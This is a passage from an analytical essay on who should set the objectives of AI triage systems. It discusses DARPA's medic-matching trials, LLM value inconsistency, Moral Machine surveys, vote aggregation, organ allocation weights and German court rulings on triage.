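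McVay and colleagues provide better evidence. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Of these, 52 were combat medics and the rest were mostly nurses, paramedics and other medical staff. Their analysis covers 64 of the 75. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by a machine that matched the participant closely, one that matched poorly and an untuned baseline.

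Participants trusted a machine more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the machines varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several. Both are statistically significant, but similarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the matched machine and the baseline, however, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

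These two results are compatible. Participants could differ widely in how much they trust machines in general, yet each trust the matched machine slightly more than the baseline. The match would then explain little of the overall variation in trust, but everyone would choose the matched machine.

The 85% is also less impressive than it sounds, because participants had to choose between two machines and could not choose a human medic. Someone who would have trusted neither machine with a patient still counted towards the result. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the second phase's target as 85% of human decisions delegated to AI, but Kitware's other account describes the target as a preference for matched machines over baseline ones. The trial measured that preference, which is much easier to achieve than delegation.

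McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted how people behaved in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties. This suggests that the probes measure more than how a medic answers questionnaires.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, reports that participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Hiding this keeps people's general feelings about AI out of the results, but a medic in the field would know she was handing patients to a machine, which might change her decision.

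### Why trust is a poor test of the choices

If a medic wrongly neglects some patients, a machine that matches her decisions will neglect them too, and she will probably trust it more as a result. The programme would score this as a success. Medics have skills that engineers and ethicists lack, but neither medical skill nor a philosophy degree makes someone right about whether a thief should wait for treatment.

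One of the programme's own studies shows that trust may depend little on expertise. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI's decision matched a participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by 87%. Explanations from the AI helped most when the participant already agreed with it. The participants weren't specially qualified to recognise a good triage decision, so their trust mostly reflected whether the AI agreed with them.

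A medic deciding whether to delegate would also want to know how often the machine misreads injuries. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on how closely the machine's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do. A robot that shares a medic's priorities but takes one unconscious person in five for dead could lead to more deaths than one with slightly different priorities and better sensors. If only the robot can reach a flooded basement, it may be worth sending even though the medic would make some choices differently.

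The trials asked people who would hand over decisions to machines, but not the casualties whose treatment would depend on those decisions. *Who is more trustworthy?*, a study of trust in AI and human triage doctors, cites many studies in which patients preferred human care. That evidence comes from ordinary medicine, and someone trapped under a beam might prefer a robot's help now to waiting an hour for a medic. But they could reasonably object if the robot had copied its priorities from a medic who puts her own unit first.

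Somebody also has to choose the medic, and as with a panel of ethicists, that choice can amount to choosing the objective. Dstl imagines that the principles of one experienced medic could guide many practitioners. If a hundred robots used her profile, any unusual priorities she had would affect every casualty they triaged across a city. A commander who wanted soldiers back in the fight could search the profiles for a medic who would put soldiers first.

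### What the programme's defenders can say

The main question in DARPA's *In the Moment* research programme is factual. DARPA says the programme investigates whether matching a machine to individual people affects their willingness to delegate to it where experts disagree. Either answer would be useful, and a positive one would not commit anyone to using such machines. DARPA adds that most earlier work on matching AI to human values concerned low-stakes uses such as chat, where the main aim was to prevent offensive behaviour.

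Its defenders can also argue that if experts disagree and a developer builds one answer into every machine, the developer overrules some medics without resolving the disagreement. The treatment casualties receive already depends on which medic reaches them. Measuring the differences between medics at least makes them visible, and an army might learn for the first time how many of its medics favour their own unit.

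Smith and colleagues also argue that some decisions must happen within seconds, too fast for human oversight, and they quote the programme's aim of machines that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities". Their example of a hard emergency is the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, after which one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. But staff there made their triage decisions over several hours, which would have left time for a person to check at least some of a machine's suggestions. Turek said in 2023 that he expected the research to support both fully automated systems and partly automated ones that people could override.

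The advisers on ethics and law are a further safeguard, though their role is only to advise. DARPA (2024) devoted a podcast episode to their work with the research teams.

### Merit, loyalty and the Geneva Convention

In war, the law already settles whether medics may treat a comrade before a stranger, even if experts disagree. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, allows only "urgent medical reasons" to determine the order of treatment. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook states the same rule.

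A high affiliation focus conflicts with this rule. So does a high merit focus, because blame for a fight is not a medical factor. If the thief and the person who tried to stop him were wounded soldiers, only the untuned model's choice would be lawful, not the steered model's.

Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between people whose injuries are comparable. On a plain reading, Article 12 applies to this preference even if, as a defender might say, it only breaks ties. When two soldiers have equally urgent injuries, shared unit membership is not a medical reason to treat one of them first, so drawing lots would be safer.

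The other two attributes fit the law more easily. A medic who stays under cover during shooting is not ranking her patients, and one who leaves a stable patient to search for others may have a good medical reason.

Measuring a medic's affiliation focus breaks no law, and a machine set to a score of zero would comply with Article 12 better than many people do. The problem would be using a high score as a target. Some of this research is carelessly worded on this point. In one definition, *DecisionFlow* allows the model to favour people from its own unit or of high social status, and claims that this "aligns with the broader strategic and moral objectives of the military medical system". The ATRACT checklist, by contrast, ranks need above allegiance.

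An army could fix the weights for merit and affiliation at zero in every machine and let medics set only the rest. The machines would then do worse by the programme's own measure, because a medic who favours her unit would no longer have a perfect match and might trust the machine a little less. Accepting that loss of trust seems clearly right. But the objective would no longer come from the trusted medic alone, because the law would limit which of her priorities the machine may copy.

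Article 12 applies in armed conflict, so it would not bind a fire service after an earthquake. A fire service that used the army's software would need a reason other than Article 12 to turn those two settings off.

### The priorities a model has before anyone sets them

The four attributes leave out a great deal, including age, pregnancy and whether a casualty has children. The language model's existing tendencies may fill these gaps, and they can be strong. Chen and colleagues gave untuned models triage scenarios in which one option scored high on an attribute and the other scored low. No medic or rescue service had asked the models to favour either option. GPT-4o picked the high option 85.5% of the time, a medium-sized Qwen model 82% and a smaller one 61%, so the larger models were more one-sided.

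An early study tested whether examples could change such tendencies. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three models 200 pairs of invented patients competing for one clinic appointment the next day. He compared their choices with his own as a physician. Then he showed them 100 of his decisions on other pairs and tried again. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

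| Model | Before the examples | After the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If each patient in a pair is equally likely to be the right choice, a kappa of 0.17 means agreement in about 58% of cases. The examples helped one model and made the other two worse. The models were also inconsistent with themselves. Before the examples, GPT-4o's three runs through the same pairs agreed with one another slightly less than they would by chance. When Kohane told it to go by the years of healthy life each patient stood to gain, its runs became identical. But its agreement with him fell to a kappa of 0.09, which shows that a model can be consistent without matching the priorities of the person it is meant to follow.

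Kohane also prompted the models to explain their choices. The explanations from all three cited priority for the worst-off, but in Gemini's this often meant the older patient, while in the other two models' it usually meant the sicker one. A rescue service that read only the stated principle would have missed the difference. These models are now obsolete, and the study used one doctor's opinions about routine appointments, so its figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would match a medic.

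Later work examines whether language models have stable values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values models express in answers of different lengths and reports inconsistencies across uses and subject areas. This matters for triage because a drone's software might need a one-word answer, while its developers might have tested it by reading long explanations.

Other researchers had argued that language models develop coherent values as they grow, and had calculated "exchange rates" between lives, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. They asked a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then worked out a utility for each outcome that would explain the choices. But these choices show only the differences between utilities. If saving a person in one country has a utility of 4 and saving a person in another has a utility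 of 2, the first life seems to be worth two of the second. Adding 10 to both utilities would explain the choices equally well but change the ratio to 14 to 12. An exchange rate is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a zero point for the utilities.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) uses "no change" as the zero point and compares the same model across different deployment settings. Models ranked countries in a different order depending on the setting. The earlier work had treated such preferences as fixed properties of a model.

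If a model always undervalued people from one country, a rescue service could measure the bias once and correct for it. But if the bias depends on the setting, a chat test may not reveal how the model will treat tourists when it processes a drone's sensor reports from a collapsed hotel. The service would then have to test the whole system as it planned to use it, changing only the casualties' nationalities, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

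## Asking the public, by survey, vote or deliberation

Disaster victims have the most to lose from a triage machine's decisions, but they get no say if a panel of ethicists sets its objectives or if it copies a trusted medic. Perhaps the victims should choose the objectives themselves.

### The choice of the person affected

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argued that passengers should make some of a self-driving car's ethical choices. Suppose you are riding in one on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls at the mouth of a tunnel. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar thinks there is no right answer that a designer could apply to every passenger. For you it is an end-of-life decision, and in medicine patients make those themselves, such as whether to have CPR or chemotherapy. A designer who chose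 for you, he argues, would be guilty of what doctors call paternalism. Millar accepts that a car can't ask its owner about every possible crash, and would require consent only where the choice is serious enough.

A patient who refuses CPR decides only about her own life, but the passenger also decides about the life of the child, who has no access to the car's settings. Millar's comparison with CPR is therefore a good argument for letting a passenger sacrifice herself but a poor one for letting her sacrifice someone else.

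In triage, almost every choice involves conflicting wishes. If three casualties need one ambulance and each wants to go first, no machine can do what all three want. One person's wishes may also conflict. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in six online studies that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in cars that protected passengers. Residents might likewise vote for a robot that saves the most lives, but beg it to stay with them if they are trapped, even when it could save more people elsewhere.

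Millar's argument now supports only a casualty's right to give way, by refusing treatment or letting someone else go first. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a small pilot in which eight people ranked how a delivery robot should behave when it and a person needed the same lift. If the robot was carrying urgent mail, they thought it should explain this and ask whether the person was in a hurry. A rescue robot could likewise explain the situation to casualties who are awake and ask whether they want to give way. However, unconscious people can't answer, and people in shock may give up their places too readily. The robot still needs a rule for when nobody gives way, and the people who might one day need the robot would have to agree on that rule together.

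### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants from such a rule was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car with failed brakes. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. Each session had 13 such accidents, which varied nine factors, including age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine Experiment* that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

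The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared the young about three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than they spared the old. They had weaker preferences for saving women, athletes and executives. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in Latin America. A rescue robot that followed the world average would therefore favour the young more than many people in Japan want, and less than many in Latin America want.

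Some of the preferences are hard to defend. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, noted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that people put dogs ahead of criminals. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the worry that designers who followed the results would build popular bias into vehicles. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know what the public thinks, though they don't have to follow it, because a government that gives children no priority should expect a backlash the first time a car kills some. That is a reason to explain a policy carefully, but it doesn't give survey respondents the right to set it.

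Visitors to the Moral Machine website also chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Its scenarios specify who will live and who will die, but in a real disaster the machine has only probabilities. The 39.61 million decisions therefore cannot show whether people would send a robot to one person with a 90% chance of survival or to three with a 25% chance each.

### When people can ask for equal treatment

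The Moral Machine website did not let visitors choose to treat people equally regardless of age or sex. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option. Its main study analysed the answers of 2,352 people in the US and the UK. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save the women, but among those who could also choose to treat the two groups equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. Most people wanted equal treatment on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

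In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the new option was worded more attractively than the others. Two of the answers involved killing somebody, while the third, "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study, with 843 people, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half of the questions support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

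The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after their session. Someone who thought age should not matter could set that slider to the middle. Most visitors still favoured the young, saving more lives and people crossing legally, but the most common setting for sex and fitness was equal treatment. In their earlier choices, people had favoured executives over the homeless, but they used the sliders to treat the two groups the same. However, the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier answers, which may have pulled people towards preferences they would not have volunteered.

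The evidence is fairly strong that people do not want machines to consider sex or social status, but it is unclear what they want done about age. A rescue service could get a majority for or against favouring children, depending on how it asked.

Requiring equal treatment also does not determine how the machine should choose. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the choice. But a car that ignores sex could pick at random between a man and a woman, alternate from one accident to the next, or always stay on course. When Paulo and colleagues offered rules like these, the most popular was to stay on course.

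A rescue robot has no obvious equivalent of staying on course, because if it does nothing, it saves nobody. The nearest equivalent is probably to continue towards whoever it found first. This is impartial in Paulo and colleagues' sense, but it gives people near the robot's base a large advantage. Somebody who chose "treat everyone equally" in a survey might be dismayed to learn that an engineer had implemented it this way.

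### From individual choices to a predicted vote

The Moral Machine began as a way to describe what people think. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that some of its creators then proposed using the answers to make decisions. Their system, which Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, has four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The computer stores every outcome as 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male doctors would die.
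2. **Learn each voter's weights.** The computer finds the 23 weights that best explain one voter's choices. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its numbers. The model assumes that voters usually pick the outcome with the higher score but sometimes waver. If two outcomes score the same, the voter picks each half the time, and if one scores a point more, the voter picks it 84% of the time.
3. **Average the weights.** The mean of all the voters' weights becomes a single set for society.
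4. **Decide.** In an emergency, the car scores its options with the average weights and takes the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied their voting method to 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. They would use it only for dilemmas that a car had no technical way to avoid and that the law did not settle. They average the weights of everyone's models beforehand because a car with a split second to act would not have time to run 1.3 million models.

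They tested the averaging shortcut on 3,000 dilemmas against a slower simulated vote among the individual models. The two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with the simulated vote, but the models may not match the real voters, who had answered only 14 questions on average. In a simulation with invented voters whose true weights were known, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%.

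Averaging voters' weights can overrule the majority. Suppose that in the flooded building, room A offers 0.9 expected survivors and 13.5 life-years, and room B offers 0.75 and 37.5. Two voters care only about survivors and give each survivor a weight of 10. A third cares only about life-years and gives each year a weight of 0.25. The average weights are 6.67 per survivor and 0.083 per year, so A scores 7.1 and B scores 8.1. The robot goes to B although two of the three voters prefer A. The third voter outweighs the other two because the model gives large weights to people who hardly ever waver, so someone with a simple, rigid view counts for more than someone who finds the choice hard. Such reversals seem to be rare with more than a million voters, but a town that surveyed 50 people should check for them.

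Counting votes directly has a problem of its own. Suppose a robot can reach only one of a child, a paramedic and the most badly hurt person, and three voters rank them like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Child | Paramedic | Badly hurt |
| Jon | Paramedic | Badly hurt | Child |
| Kofi | Badly hurt | Child | Paramedic |

Two of the three put the child before the paramedic, two put the paramedic before the badly hurt person, and two put the badly hurt person before the child. The majority's preferences run in a circle, which theorists call a Condorcet cycle. If the robot compares casualties in pairs and keeps the winner, the person it rescues depends on which pair it compares first.

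Average weights give every casualty one score, so they cannot produce a circle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) show in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* that many well-known voting rules pick the same winner when preferences come from models of this general kind, so a designer need not defend one rule over another. But the rules agree because the models assume that society's preferences fit a single list of scores. If the real preferences run in a circle, a majority would have preferred someone other than the casualty the software picks.

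### Survey weights in kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave the public's survey answers a smaller role, using them only to break ties in a kidney exchange. Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a match. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

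They first asked 100 people online to name characteristics that ought and ought not to count. Eighty named age as something that should count and ten as something that should not, although the instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated the 80. Drinking, diet and similar habits came next, followed by general health. Then 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. From their answers, Freedman and colleagues worked out a score for each patient:

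| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

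If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a random respondent picks the first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). It therefore predicts that respondents will pick the top patient over the one below in 1/1.236, or 81%, of comparisons.

The top patient's score in the table is about four times the next, but this does not mean that saving that patient is worth as much as saving four of the next. As Noothigattu and colleagues remark, if 90% of people would save a younger patient before an older one, it does not follow that the younger patient's life has nine times the value. Everyone might think the difference tiny and still choose the same way. Freedman and colleagues make the same point, so they did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. In their simulations, evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same matches.

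Using the public's scores to break ties still had a large effect. When the computer broke ties arbitrarily, about 62% of patients of every type found a match. With the scores, the overall rate stayed the same, but the most favoured type found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

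Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights on real patients. The respondents were not representative and received no medical advice, for example on whether skin cancer in remission shortens life. They say a real kidney exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons.

Triage software could use the same method only if it produced ties. Ties are common with transplants because they are counted in whole numbers, but computed chances of survival almost never match exactly. START, however, gives everyone with a red tag the same priority, and a service could use the public's ranking to choose among them. The service would have to accept that the ranking might then determine most of the outcomes that matter, since the red group contains the people whom a delay is most likely to kill.

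### Answers that change from day to day

All these methods assume that people would give the same answer tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout. In one hard question, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, could work 10 hours a week and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week, had one elderly dependent, was heavier and had waited longer.

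In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. When three easy questions were repeated, people picked the patient they chose most often more than 99% of the time. On three hard questions, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people always gave the same answer when a question was repeated.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. Predictions from two models of the same person on different days matched about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than predictions from models of different people, which matched about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the models, since even an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules reached only 89%.

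People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause. They changed their minds most when the two patients were close by their own standards. Some may have been indifferent, which is reasonable. Designers, however, need answers to these close questions. Easy questions can show that someone cares more about a life saved than about one further year. But the choice between rooms A and B depends on whether that person's weight for a further year is above or below 1/160 of a life, and a researcher can only find that out by asking about close cases.

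Surveying more people helps if their answers change at random, because the changes cancel out. It doesn't help if something shifts everyone's answers at once, such as a week of television pictures from a collapsed school. Asking again later is a better safeguard. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling the same people repeatedly to separate lasting views from passing ones. Boerstler and colleagues think no policy this important should rest on asking people only once. Their samples were small and their participants had nothing at stake, so patients or doctors might give steadier answers. Their study doesn't support leaving the choice to experts instead, who may waver just as much.

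### The Seattle committee

Unlike a survey, deliberation gives people time, information and a chance to hear and argue with other people's reasons before they answer. Its best-known use in medicine went badly. In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner developed a tube that made long-term kidney dialysis possible, and far more people needed it than his centre could treat. Doctors ruled out patients who were medically unsuitable, and an anonymous committee of seven then chose among the rest. Most of its members were lay people, and they included a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader.

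The committee had no fixed criteria. Its members discussed candidates' marriages, jobs, savings, education and church attendance. After *Life* magazine described their meetings in 1962, critics accused the members of judging people by their own middle-class values. The problem ended only after 1972, when Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure and the new funding removed the shortage.

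A citizens' panel that sets rules for a triage machine would differ from the Seattle dialysis committee, which opponents of public involvement often cite. The committee's members judged named individuals from their files, in secret, and nobody could predict or challenge their reasons. A panel would choose a formula before anyone is hurt and could publish it. It could still go wrong in the same way if it adopted a vague criterion such as "value to the community", since someone would then have to write a particular idea of value, such as a banker's or a minister's, into the software.

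### The Maryland forums

A later project in Maryland asked the public what rules hospitals should use to allocate ventilators in a severe flu pandemic. The critical-care doctor Lee Daugherty Biddison and her colleagues held 15 half-day forums around the state with 324 participants. Some forums were for the general public and others for health workers and disaster responders. Trained facilitators led small groups through six possible principles, including saving the most lives, a lottery, and "first come, first served". Participants filled in a survey before and after the discussion, and note-takers recorded their reasons.

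In results published in 2018, participants most supported saving the people most likely to survive the illness and those most likely to live longer afterwards, but they did not want these to be the only considerations. The clearest disagreement with expert guidance was over taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. Many participants saw this as different from withholding the ventilator in the first place, though most ethicists treat the two as equivalent.

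That disagreement matters for robots because a robot that leaves a patient in mid-treatment to save two others does something similar. Experts setting the formula alone might have allowed this without expecting any objection. The forums show where experts should explain their choices to the public, though they don't prove the experts wrong. The method also has limits. "Survival, but not only survival" is a sensible conclusion after half a day of discussion, but an engineer could not code it, and the researchers had to turn the discussions into a scoring system themselves.

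### Public input on donated lungs

The US organ transplant network has gone further and used public input to help set actual weights. Since March 2023, it has ranked people who need a lung on a 100-point scale:

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height or immune system that makes a match hard to find | 15 |
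| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Ease of getting the lung to the patient | 10 |

While designing the scale, the network invited the public to an online exercise. Participants compared two considerations at a time, saying which mattered more and by how much. A standard calculation turns such answers into weights. For example, if someone thinks urgency matters three times as much as distance, those two would get weights of 75% and 25%. A committee compared the results with its own judgement and with simulations of who would receive lungs, then proposed the final weights, which the network's board approved.

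Participants in the exercise state weights directly, so nobody has to infer them from choices between invented patients. The simulations let people see the effect of a weight before they committed to it. Even so, under the first version, patients with blood type O received fewer lungs than the network had intended, and the network changed the points for blood type within months. A rescue service would not get such quick feedback, so it would need to rely more on simulated disasters.

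Anyone could take part in the exercise on lung weights, but people who work in transplantation were much more likely to hear of it, and the committee could depart from the answers. The public therefore did not, strictly speaking, choose the weights. The process was still much more open than in kidney exchanges, where, according to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

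### Minorities

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that a majority may write its own advantage into the machine. City residents could vote for a rule that always searches the city first. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens when software averages people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues' system does. They imagined a majority and a minority, each united, and counted only the cases on which the two disagree. One might expect a minority of 30% to get its way in 30% of those. It gets less, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart:

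| How often the two groups agree | Share of disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| Two pairs in three | 28% |
| One pair in two | 26% |
| One pair in six | 13% |

These figures come from Feffer and colleagues' model for two considerations and assume that people answer honestly. If people exaggerate to pull the average their way, the majority can cancel the minority's influence altogether. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever this contest reaches an equilibrium.

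The figures are less bad than they look. Averaging honest answers does more for minorities than an ordinary majority vote on each case, which would give them nothing. A proportional share is also not always desirable. If 30% of a town wanted robots to leave foreigners until last, it would be wrong to let them win even one dispute in ten.

Feffer and colleagues discuss a proportional alternative, which is to pick one person at random for each decision and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes something similar, in which the computer draws its tie-breaking weights at random from the distribution of people's answers. This seems reasonable in a kidney exchange. But in a disaster, whether the robot treats a child first could depend on whether the computer had drawn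 the weights of someone who favours children. Many people would more readily accept a lottery that chose between the casualties directly.

A more promising reply is to restrict what people may vote on. A service could leave sex and status out of the software, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted. It could also leave out nationality, and legal limits on majorities may require all of these exclusions. A majority could still harm a minority by choosing a measure that looks neutral. For example, if city residents voted for the most rescues per hour, the machines could neglect outlying villages even though the vote never mentioned them. Simulations help because panel members who see the deaths on a map can't later say they didn't know where people would die. Deliberation also helps, provided that it includes someone from the villages.

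### People who were never asked

Most participants in a survey or forum are not the people who later need rescuing. Boerstler and colleagues list as a limitation that their participants had no stake in the answers. But a stake can distort judgement as well as improve it, since people who are already trapped would mostly ask to be rescued first. Before an earthquake, residents don't know who will be trapped, so they have a reason to want a rule that is good for all of them. Taurek saw this advantage in the islanders' agreement about their rescue ship.

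This reply works only for people whose prospects are about the same. A woman with advanced heart disease and a farmer two valleys from the drone base already know that some rules would put them last. For them, even an impartial vote by their healthier and better-placed neighbours is a decision made by others. Random selection can also leave such people out. If 3% of a region's people live in its outlying valleys, a panel of 50 chosen at random has about a one in five chance of including none of them. Organisers would have to reserve places for people with the most to lose from the likely rules, and should let them question the engineers about range and sensors. Tourists, migrant workers and small children will also need rescue, and no panel of residents can be relied on to represent them.

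## Objectives fixed by legislatures and courts

A legislature can make one rule for everyone in its territory, including the tourists and small children whom a panel of residents may fail to represent. People disadvantaged by the rule can challenge it in court. In Germany, disabled people and then doctors have gone to court over triage. The two cases dealt with who may set the priorities as well as what they should be.

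### The duty to protect disabled people

When COVID-19 reached Germany, there was no law on whom to treat if intensive care beds ran out. Many doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine, to give priority to the patients most likely to survive treatment. Nine people with disabilities or chronic illnesses complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had failed to protect them. They feared that doctors would count their impairments as signs of a poor prognosis.

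The court ruled in favour of eight of them in December 2021. The reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) has four steps:

1. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The state must also protect disabled people from such treatment by others.
2. Parliament normally has wide discretion over how to do this, but it must act when lives are at stake and the people at risk cannot protect themselves.
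3. The risk was real. Expert bodies reported that doctors often misjudge disabled people's quality of life. DIVI had ruled out disability as a reason for low priority, but it treated "frailty" as a bad sign and referred to a frailty scale developed for other purposes. Someone who needs help every day can easily score as frail.
4. Parliament had done nothing effective about the risk, so it had violated the constitution and had to act as soon as possible.

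The court accepted one criterion, the chance of surviving the acute illness, because applying it does not involve judging what a life is worth. It objected to ranking patients by long-term survival, since disabled people with shorter life expectancies would regularly be ranked lower. Suppose two patients with pneumonia will die without the only ventilator. One has a muscle-wasting disease, a 60% chance of surviving the pneumonia if treated, and perhaps 15 years to live after that. The other has a 50% chance and could live another 40 years. Under the court's criterion, the first patient gets the ventilator. A doctor who counted life-years would choose the second, whose expected gain is 20 years rather than nine. A formula that includes a weight for each further year of life would have to set that weight to zero to match the court's criterion.

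Parliament could still choose how to protect disabled people. It could write criteria into law, require several people to make each decision, require written records or improve medical training. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, noted that the court had expressly decided only that parliament must prevent people from being disadvantaged because of a disability. But he argued that parliament would have to regulate triage as a whole, because a rule against discrimination makes sense only as part of a general triage law.

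### The law of 2022

Parliament chose a narrower law, which became a new section of the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany*, doctors had to allocate intensive care solely by each patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and disregard disability, age and frailty. The section applied only when an infectious disease had at least contributed to the shortage, but in that case it covered every patient, including someone hurt in a car crash. Two experienced intensive care doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third joined them.

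The law also banned "ex-post triage", which meant that doctors could not take a bed or a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Many participants in the Maryland forums had also opposed such reallocation. The ban combined the law's survival criterion with a version of first-come, first-served. If there is one ventilator, and a patient with a 20% chance of survival arrives an hour before one with an 80% chance, the first patient keeps it. If both had arrived together, the second would have got it.

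### The doctors' complaint

Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, describes how fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged the law in the same court. They won in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November.

Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a casebook for law students, quotes the reasoning. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects the freedom to practise an occupation. For doctors this includes "freedom of therapy", which lets them treat patients by medical standards without outside instructions on professional matters. The triage rules interfered with that freedom. A legislature may limit it only by a law it has the power to pass, and any power the Basic Law does not give to the federation stays with the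 16 states.

The federation has power over "measures against" communicable diseases. The court held that this covers containing or preventing disease, whereas the triage rules dealt with a consequence of an epidemic and would not prevent any infections. It also rejected other possible grounds for federal power. One was that triage by its nature needs a single national rule, but the court saw no reason why the states could not make suitable rules themselves. Two of the eight judges dissented.

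The order made the rules void from the start. Because the federation had no power to make them, the court did not decide whether the survival criterion or the ban on withdrawing treatment was an acceptable limit on doctors' freedom. It also rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience because they had described their work in general rather than particular treatment decisions.

### What parliament, the states and doctors can now decide

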